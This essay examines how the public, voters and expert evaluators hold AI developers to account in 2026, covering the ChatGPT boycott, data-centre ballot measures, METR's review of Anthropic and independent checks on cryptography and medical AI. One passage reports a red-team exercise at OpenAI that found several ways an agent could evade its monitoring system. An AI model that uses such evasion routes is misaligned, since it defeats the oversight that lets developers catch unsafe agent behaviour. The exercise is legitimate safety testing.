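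These percentages don't measure how many people left, and neither do the campaign's own figures. The campaign claimed 1.5 million participants by 2 March (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*), then 2.5 million, and later over four million. But according to FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, the 2.5 million included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott on social media. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been about 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. A commenter on the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting ChatGPT* also noted that OpenAI saves computing costs when non-paying users leave, although their departure might worry investors.

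In June, the campaign was still urging people to delete ChatGPT, though the news that had made it famous had passed and OpenAI was considering selling shares to the public. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described it as a youth-led movement. By then, ChatGPT had become the fastest app to reach a billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Its market share had dropped below half in March and reached 46.4 percent by the end of May. The boycott may have contributed, but the share had been falling since September 2025, and Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, held 27.7 percent.

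### What OpenAI changed, and why people left

On 2 March, OpenAI announced new contract language in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The new terms exclude domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons" (roughly, citizens and permanent residents), including surveillance that uses personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI also said the department had assured it that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement.

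The concession had limits. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the language but not yet signed it. RANE's *OpenAI to Amend Deal With Pentagon Amid Backlash* (2026) quotes wording that rules out "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, which leaves room for argument about intent. RANE also notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mentioned no change on autonomous weapons, another main point of dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Intercept (2026) thought OpenAI's confused explanations only raised more doubts about what it would do for the government.

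OpenAI announced the change within three days of the deal, before it could have known how many subscribers would stay away, so it was probably reacting to bad publicity and the prospect of losses. The head teachers in Bovens's example similarly answered to parents who hardly ever moved their children. Nobody can separate the effect of the uninstalls from that of the press criticism. Exit and voice seem to have worked together, and the uninstalls gave journalists a striking number to report.

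The amendment is a real but narrow check on OpenAI. It restricts what one customer may do with the company's models, but it doesn't affect how the company trains them, what tests they must pass or when it releases them.

Understanding of AI seems to have played little part in people's decisions to leave. Nobody measured what they knew about AI, but most of the campaign's complaints required no technical knowledge. Alfred Stephen, a freelance software developer in Singapore who was trying other chatbots, called Brockman's donation the last straw. When an OpenAI survey asked what the company could have done to keep him, he wrote, "Don't support the fascist regime". He probably knew more about software than most users, but anyone who followed the news could have made the same objection.

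His answer also gave OpenAI his exact reason for leaving, which an uninstall alone would not have done. Other users had several grievances at once. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o two weeks before the Pentagon deal, and TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* lists that decision and new sponsored links among the sources of discontent. The slower decline in market share is therefore harder to interpret than the jump in uninstalls the day after the deal.

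The surveillance issue may have been harder to understand than the donation. To see why purchased data mattered, someone had to know that the government could buy information about people and use AI to help search it. But only a few critics needed to work this out and explain it. Anthropic's public refusal then gave everyone else a simple comparison between two companies, which customers seldom get when the issue is how thoroughly a developer tested its model.

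In The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT*, the writer Rutger Bregman argues that great boycotts succeeded because they required so little of people, such as buying a different brand of coffee. Switching from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini is similarly easy, but giving up AI altogether would not be. In October 2026 Cyrus Beschloss, who runs the company Verb, observed that people who call themselves opponents of AI and data centres still use AI (TechSpot, *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?*, 2026). People can reasonably use a product and still want the law to restrain its maker, although TechSpot's headline calls the opponents' use of AI hypocrisy.

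## Informed voters and the power to demand rules

Voting avoids two weaknesses of boycotts. People can vote for restraints on an AI developer even if they have never used its products, and a law applies to the company whether or not its customers would have left. But voters need some idea of what to ask for, and political scientists have long doubted that voters have good reason to find out.

### Why a sensible voter may not study

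In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs explained why staying uninformed can be a sensible choice for a voter, which economists call rational ignorance. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so a voter gains almost nothing by working out which candidate would serve her best, and the work takes time.

Suppose two candidates for Congress disagree about AI, and the better candidate's rules would be worth $1,000 to one voter. She has a one in a million chance of casting the deciding vote. Twenty hours of study would raise her chance of picking the better candidate from 60 to 80 percent. The expected benefit of studying is then

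0.000001 × 0.2 × $1,000 = $0.0002

or a fiftieth of a cent. If she values her time at $10 an hour, studying costs her $200, a million times as much.

The calculation changes if she cares about other people. If the rules would be worth $1,000 to each of 10 million people, their combined expected benefit is $2,000, which is well worth twenty hours of her time. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan used this kind of argument in 2007 to explain why people vote. But a public-spirited voter could also spend those hours on schools, hospitals or foreign policy instead of AI.

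Downs recognised that people also pick up political information without looking for it. Customers receive an electricity bill, for example, whether or not they care about energy policy, but they receive nothing comparable when an AI developer cuts its safety tests short.

### What a public can judge

In *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925), the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that democratic theory expects the impossible of citizens, because their own lives leave them too little time to form sound opinions on every public question. He did not expect schools to solve this, because new problems appear faster than teachers can understand and teach them. He wanted specialists to supply officials with facts. The public would step in only when the people in charge failed to settle a dispute, and would choose a side by crude signs, such as which side would let its claims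 be examined.

The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis but not the remedy. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he warned that experts who lose touch with everyone else end up serving their own interests. He also argued that experts need other people to tell them where the trouble is, just as a shoemaker who knows best how to mend a shoe still needs the wearer to say that it pinches. Dewey thought citizens could leave specialist investigations to others if public debate improved enough for citizens to judge what the findings meant for their common concerns.

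Both men would have left the testing of AI models to specialists, and would have disagreed mainly about who tells the specialists what to look for. Dewey's point that the wearer knows where the shoe pinches is a good argument for listening to people who live beside a noisy data centre, but a weaker one when a model has a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet, because nobody feels the effects until the harm is done.

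The historian Michael Schudson proposed a less demanding ideal in *The Good Citizen* (1998). His "monitorial" citizen scans for trouble rather than studying every issue, like a parent watching small children at a swimming pool, who looks idle but is ready to jump in. A course for such citizens could be short, since they would mainly need to recognise trouble and know whom to alert. But they also need to notice it in time. The company Applied Digital's plan for a data centre in Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, became public in August 2025, and the city council approved it the following month, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Residents who scanned the local news now and then could easily have missed their chance to object.

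### Cues in place of knowledge

Voters may not need to understand an issue if they know where others stand on it. In November 1988, Californians voted on five complicated insurance measures. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls (*Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, 1994). People who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like people who knew the details, while people who knew neither voted differently.

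This was one survey, and voters who had noticed the industry's position may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the election result is encouraging. The only measure to pass was Proposition 103, which the industry opposed and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader supported. It made insurers get approval for their rates from an elected state commissioner, which gave the commissioner the power to audit companies that voters could not have audited themselves.

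As Lupia and Mathew McCubbins explain in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), cues work only when voters have reason to think that the person endorsing a measure understands it and either shares their interests or would be penalized for misleading them. A known opponent can be just as useful, as the insurers were, because voters can do the opposite of what the opponent recommends. Cues mislead people who are wrong about an endorser's interests or don't know who is paying for the message. They may also give the least help to the voters who need them most. In mock elections that Richard Lau and David Redlawsk ran for a 2001 study, cues made politically knowledgeable participants more likely to choose the candidate who best matched their views, but made novices less likely to do so.

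Voters lack the simple cue on AI that Californians had in 1988, because the AI industry is divided. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Its rival, Public First, favours stricter rules and has substantial support from Anthropic.

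A voter who hears only that an AI company backed an advertisement can't tell which position it promotes, and the names of the two networks don't make this clear. Their funding is also hard to follow. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that none of it was spent on elections, while the company's chief executive personally gave Public First $1 million. AI literacy courses could teach people to look up who funds a campaign, which takes a few minutes and is probably more useful at election time than knowing how a language model predicts the next word.

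### What voters decided about data centres

Americans voted on part of the AI industry on 3 November 2026, when 41 local measures on data centres were on ballots in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) found that voters took the restrictive side in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They also defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres, including four proposals to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio.

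Port Washington, a Wisconsin suburb with a large data centre project, held the first US referendum against data centres in April 2026, and voted by about two to one to restrict future ones (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). In June, 88 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). By mid-November, the restrictive side had won 46 of the year's 47 votes (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

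Voters achieved less than these numbers suggest. Nine of the 41 measures in November were advisory, including all seven in Illinois. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) overstates the results by saying that voters everywhere but Harwood banned construction or halted all planned facilities. Some measures only set conditions. For example, Perry, Ohio, will require developers of very large data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks.

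Voters' objections were mostly about daily life. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) sets worries about water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on local grids against the promise of jobs, investment and tax revenue. The campaign in Monterey Park presented its ban as a way to protect air, drinking water, health and utility rates.

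People can judge a data centre's local effects without knowing how AI works. A resident can hear a cooling fan, compare this year's electricity bill with last year's, and drive to a town that already has a data centre. She also knows how much noise and expense she will put up with. The company needs the town's permission before it builds, so residents have a decision to influence and a deadline for doing so. A developer usually needs nobody's permission to train a model, and it announces no hearing. The model's effects may appear years later in another country, and specialists still disagree about which test results should stop a release.

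Even visible harm can attract attention too late. In Clarksville, Arkansas, opposition to a $6.6 billion data centre began only after the company had started clearing trees, according to Platt's *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (2026). Residents collected 425 signatures for each of two referendums, but the referendums were about the project's financing, not whether the company could build it. On 1 December, voters approved up to $55 billion in bonds, according to Platt's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). Construction was already under way, so they faced a different choice from voters who could still keep a data centre out.

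Harwood, the one exception in November, is the most interesting case for anyone who hopes voters will set up checks, because its voters rejected the beginnings of a real one by 325 to 105. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, describes the measure, which would have required an independent professional review of the technical information about large projects, at least one public hearing, and written findings based on substantial evidence. These requirements would have provided outside information, a standard for decisions, and the possibility of refusal.

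Greenwood's headline misdescribes the vote, because the measure would not have affected the data centre that the council had already approved and would have applied to other industries too. Mayor Blake Hankey reasonably objected that the requirements were too expensive for so small a city. But Harwood's voters also had strong cues from the mayor's opposition and from mailers against the measure that the regional chamber of commerce helped pay for. Michael Swartz, who campaigned for the measure, complained that someone had rewritten the ballot summary to make the proposal sound more burdensome, and said he would probably have voted no if he had read only the summary. Without a survey like Lupia's, nobody can tell whether these cues misled voters or helped them reach the decision they would have made after studying the text.

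A ban on a data centre restrains a developer only indirectly. Developers build elsewhere if only some towns refuse, but if enough do, computing power becomes scarcer and more expensive, and developers may train fewer or smaller models. The AI Now Institute, an American research and advocacy group, has urged campaigners to focus on the industry's material effects and identified data centres as an issue that could unite people across party lines. The ballot results support that advice as a way to win votes. But a town could win everything it asked for on water and noise without changing how any model is trained or tested.

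### Concern, knowledge or organisation

Trapnell cites an October 2026 Ohio poll in which 71 percent supported a temporary ban on new data centres. Americans' concern about AI extends beyond data centres. In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 58 percent of adults were more worried about the government not going far enough in regulating AI than about it going too far.

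Pew also surveyed AI experts, and 56 percent shared the worry about weak regulation. They know far more about AI than the public does, yet they were about equally likely to want stricter rules. The two groups may have wanted different rules, and many of the experts earned their living from AI. But the result gives no reason to expect a course to greatly increase demand for regulation.

Public concern does not automatically become law. Maine's legislature voted to pause data centre construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Voters in several Maine towns then approved local restrictions in November. Bills about AI models have also had mixed results. California's governor vetoed one in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in 2025. New York's RAISE Act became law that year after the governor negotiated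 changes. Both laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators wrote them with help from specialists and campaign groups, and most voters have probably never heard of either.

The industry tried to influence who would write the next laws. Its super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to figures Stan reports. The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and did not clearly disagree with him.

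After the primaries, the networks became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had given voters a three-word cue by calling her "Data Center Darline". White (2026) estimates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency and AI industries together spent $250 million, and that most of their spending on competitive races went to losing candidates.

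The results don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, because Republicans did badly in general. Democrats gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, according to Bonatesta. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, including those the pro-regulation side had supported. Political money can also have effects that don't appear in election results. White argues that the cryptocurrency industry gets much of its influence from legislators' fear of what it might spend against them, and a legislator might drop an AI bill for the same reason.

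Concern probably best explains how people voted on data centres, but the measures reached the ballot because people organised. According to Mahoney, citizens rather than officials began more than half of them, so somebody had to draft a text and collect signatures. Petitions are also most likely to succeed where feeling is strongest, so 40 wins out of 41 does not measure national opinion. Organisation could also help the other side, as the mailers in Harwood suggest. Nobody tested what voters knew, but the organisers needed to understand zoning law and petition rules at least as much as AI.

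In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why such campaigns are easier for some groups than for others. A few people who each have a lot at stake will organise more readily than millions who each have a little. The neighbours of a proposed data centre are a small group with homes to protect. Better tested models would benefit almost everyone, so each person can leave the work to somebody else. AI developers are few and have a great deal at stake, so they organise readily too.

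### Whether lessons weaken the demand for rules

AI literacy might even make the public less likely to demand rules. In *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022), the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the economist George Loewenstein distinguish two ways of looking at a social problem. The individual frame focuses on people's mistakes and how to help them choose better, while the system frame focuses on the rules, prices and incentives under which they choose. Chater and Loewenstein had promoted individual remedies for years, but came to believe that these had mostly achieved little and had drawn attention away from taxes and regulation. Companies that might face regulation have good reason to encourage this focus on individuals. One of the paper's examples is the oil company BP, which popularised the idea that people should calculate their own carbon footprints.

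Experiments on climate policy support part of the argument. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six, including one with people involved in making policy. Participants were less likely to support a carbon tax if they could also choose a nudge that enrolled households in green energy plans by default. The researchers think the nudge offered false hope of solving the problem cheaply. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve, offering it no longer reduced support for the tax, and participants still liked it.

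In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) apply the argument to AI. They complain that OpenAI's advice to check ChatGPT's answers shifts verification to users, and that companion apps remind users they are talking to software instead of changing the design that makes them forget it. They argue that public attention is limited, so blaming users leaves less of it for remedies such as compensation, product recalls and new laws. Willis made a similar complaint about financial education.

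The warning is plausible, but Maitra and colleagues offer no experiment on AI, and a lesson at least makes people think about the problem, whereas a nudge such as a default can solve a small part of it without anyone thinking about it. Researchers could test the argument by randomly assigning people to a lesson on checking chatbot answers, the same lesson plus a statement of what users cannot fix, or no lesson. They would then ask everyone whether developers should have to submit to independent testing. If Chater and Loewenstein are right, the plain lesson should reduce support for required testing, and the added statement should restore it.

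There is also evidence that individual action does not generally conflict with political action. Sparkman, Attari and Weber concluded in a 2021 study that focusing on personal behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Someone who has insulated her house may come to see herself as a person who cares about the climate, and vote accordingly. The two results are compatible if support for policy depends on whether people believe their own efforts are enough.

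Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that the public needs both literacy and regulation. They point out that protesters and legislators use "AI" to mean chatbots, surveillance cameras, killer robots and data centres, and conclude that policy meant to govern "AI" as a single thing will necessarily fail. They propose better technical education, enforceable accountability and the use of existing laws. Their conclusion about policy is too strong, because a law can define what it covers even if protesters use the term loosely. Several Ohio towns, for example, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. But somebody in each campaign had to know that megawatts were the right measure, and voters who want rules for AI models will also need someone who knows what to measure.

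## Oversight that needs inside access and technical expertise

An expert who knows what to measure in an AI model can measure it only if the developer or a law gives her access. Developers make many of their most important decisions inside the company, often before release, where the public can't see them no matter how much it learns about AI.

### What outsiders cannot see

Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this can hide a change in the pace of progress. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make it hard to argue that its models are improving no faster than before, but someone who looks only at the public models can still argue this, apart from one jump.

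Outsiders also cannot see what staff and AI agents do with models inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors internal use, but readers cannot check the description. Developers say little about the data they train models on, and they usually publish summaries of their tests rather than full results. METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that an Anthropic report from February 2026 relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research and a staff survey.

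| Hidden information | Who can obtain it | Under what power |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Evaluators such as METR, and government testing institutes | Mostly the developer's permission |
| Internal use | Evaluators; California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives summaries of risk assessments | Permission; California's SB 53 |
| Training data | The EU's AI Office, through technical documents; experts for people suing a developer | The AI Act; a court order |
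| Full test results | The AI Office; evaluators; a committee of Congress | The AI Act; permission; a subpoena |

### METR inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build their successors, outsiders may have less time to assess each generation before the next arrives. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

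Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and said it would not be surprised if the true overall figure were 1.3 or 3.

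Anthropic had given the public a lower figure in August, when it reported that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR could read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

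The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A member of the public who understood AI very well and read the August report carefully would still have had no way to find this out.

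Readers of METR's findings are not much better placed to check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible and concerns safety as well as profit, but Anthropic alone decided which evidence it applied to.

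Judged by Bovens's test of accountability, METR obtained information that no customer could, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR could judge independently because it kept control of its methods and conclusions, but the only penalty it could impose was bad publicity.

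That may still have had an effect. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for acceleration. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing does not prove that METR caused the change. But the statement is now in a document for investors, and companies that mislead investors can face lawsuits and penalties.

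### Terms that change from one review to the next

METR's access has varied. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the analysis in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, though METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, had ten business days to test the model, and let the company review and edit the summary. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a lighter review in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

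backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes a project in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, then decided which unpublished evidence METR could use. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to get around OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid the system. They also found that, when the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and reward.

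OpenAI has since announced that it monitors every such run of its most capable models. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. Even so, two people with inside access identified a fault in OpenAI's conduct precisely enough for the company to fix it, which a boycott by 300,000 customers could hardly have done.

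### The cryptographers and the lattice papers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, written with unreleased Claude models. These are much easier for outside experts to check. Cryptographers use lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, to build codes meant to withstand future quantum computers. Two American standards depend on them. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA lets a recipient check who signed a message. One of the papers describes a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind both standards.

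Rumours were circulating that an AI company had found a way to break widely used encryption. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that 21 cryptographers from universities and industry had just formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess such discoveries. Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication.

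CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards. It is faster than older attacks only when one part of the underlying problem becomes very large. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the problem has size m, and the two attacks need this many steps:

Old attack: 2^(0.3m)

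New attack: 2^(10 × (log₂ m)²)

| Size m | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2^150 steps | about 2^804 steps |
| 10,000 | 2^3,000 steps | about 2^1,766 steps |

At size 500 the new attack is far slower than the old one, and at size 10,000 it is much faster, although neither would ever finish. The real attack would need more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the smallest versions of the standards. The designers of ML-KEM and ML-DSA also add security by using more components rather than by enlarging each one, which would favour the new attack.

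Anthropic's proofs are machine-checked, which establishes that the theorems are correct but not whether anyone's bank account is at risk. To determine that, someone had to compare the theorems with the standards in use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that issued the standards, announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. The security firm Trail of Bits had reached a similar conclusion two days earlier. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

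These experts had a great advantage over METR because Anthropic had published the work they were judging. A cryptographer who thinks CIRG is too relaxed can read the papers and try to improve the attack. CIRG expects somebody to do so, and advises organisations to choose the highest security level they can support and to make their codes quick to replace. Its agreement with NIST and Trail of Bits is therefore much more reassuring than agreement among three people who had all seen the same secret file.

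CIRG cannot make anyone follow its advice. NIST has more influence, since it writes the standards that US government systems use, and it has already chosen a backup, HQC, based on different mathematics. But both bodies were judging the danger from a discovery, and neither had power over how Anthropic trained the models that made it. Disclosing the papers was also Anthropic's choice. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency described the lattice papers as separate from the unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use that had led US officials to urge a faster switch to post-quantum codes. The public has only the officials' judgement of those unpublished discoveries. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the National Security Agency in urging a fast move.

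### Physicians and a prescribing AI in Utah

Experts can also oversee a deployed AI system by reviewing its decisions, each of which leaves a record. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review decisions afterward for the next 400 patients, then check a weekly sample.

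A physician who checks a prescription has the information she needs in front of her, and a medical standard to judge it by. For the first 100 patients, she can also stop a bad prescription before it reaches anyone. In the second stage she can only correct it afterwards, and in the third she will never see most of the mistakes. That is reasonable for acne creams if the early results are good, but how much the early results can reveal depends on how rare the mistakes are. If the system makes a serious error in a share p of cases, the chance that n cases include at least one is

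1 − (1 − p)^n

If an error occurs in one case out of 100, reviewing the first 100 patients gives a 63 percent chance of finding it. If it occurs in one case out of 1,000, the chance is only about 10 percent after 100 patients and 39 percent after 500, even if the physicians recognise every error they see. So the weekly samples need to continue for as long as the system prescribes, and patients need an easy way to report side effects.

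Patients can help here because they can see the problem on their own skin. But a patient with a rash can't tell whether the system ignored something in her history or she was unlucky. Utah's physicians can find out, though they are checking how a product treats patients in one narrow use and may learn little about how a developer trained the underlying model.

### What the law lets regulators demand

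Regulators can get some access without a developer's permission. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, can demand documents from a developer, ask for access to source code, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

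The Act's rules for these models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. Four months of enforcement is little time to investigate a complicated model, so the Commission has hardly tested these powers. The powers also have a gap in the area where METR did its most useful work, because the Act largely excludes models that a company is still researching and has not yet placed on the market, and its recitals exempt some purely internal uses. A developer could therefore use a powerful model to speed up its research for some time before European law gave anyone a clear right to inspect the model.

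California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further on internal use but gives the state weaker tools. Large developers must publish their safety plans and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, since they may be the only people to notice that a summary leaves something out.

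SB 53 does not require an independent audit, though, and officials see only what the company chose to include in its summaries. Public records law does not cover the summaries or the incident reports, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the state examines them. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.005 percent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion. The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so they may not cover a developer that achieves the same abilities with less computing power.

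New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state cannot enforce it yet. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The department already employs bank and insurance examiners, whose experience is useful, but it will have to compete with developers for people who understand AI models.

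At the federal level, developers have so far promised more than the law requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) refers to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. A pledge makes it more embarrassing for a company to turn evaluators away, but evaluators still can't get a court to order access.

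### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on what makes inspectors truthful comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an honest auditor risked losing customers.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system, in which they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technical staff repeated some of the measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

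The old system had been largely corrupt. For one common pollutant, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants they audited cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. This reduction is twice the average effect of financial education on behaviour, although the outcomes are very different.

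This was a randomised trial showing that better information changed what companies did, and nobody has anything like it for AI literacy. However, it combined several reforms, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The auditors could also compare a plant's measured emissions with a legal limit, and the regulator could order a polluting plant to close. The same four researchers ran a second experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), that doubled the rate of inspections for some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, apparently because inspectors found fewer of the worst polluters on random visits than when officials chose where to go.

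AI evaluators work under a mixture of the two systems. METR accepts no cash from developers, which removes the most obvious pressure, and its criticism of Anthropic's reports shows that an evaluator can contradict the company that invited it. But Anthropic still picks its evaluators. Legislators could copy most of the Gujarat reform by funding evaluations through a levy on developers, letting a public body assign the evaluators, and having a second team recheck part of the private evidence. Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can do the work.

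### Capture and scarce staff

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. It also accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell use of their models. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

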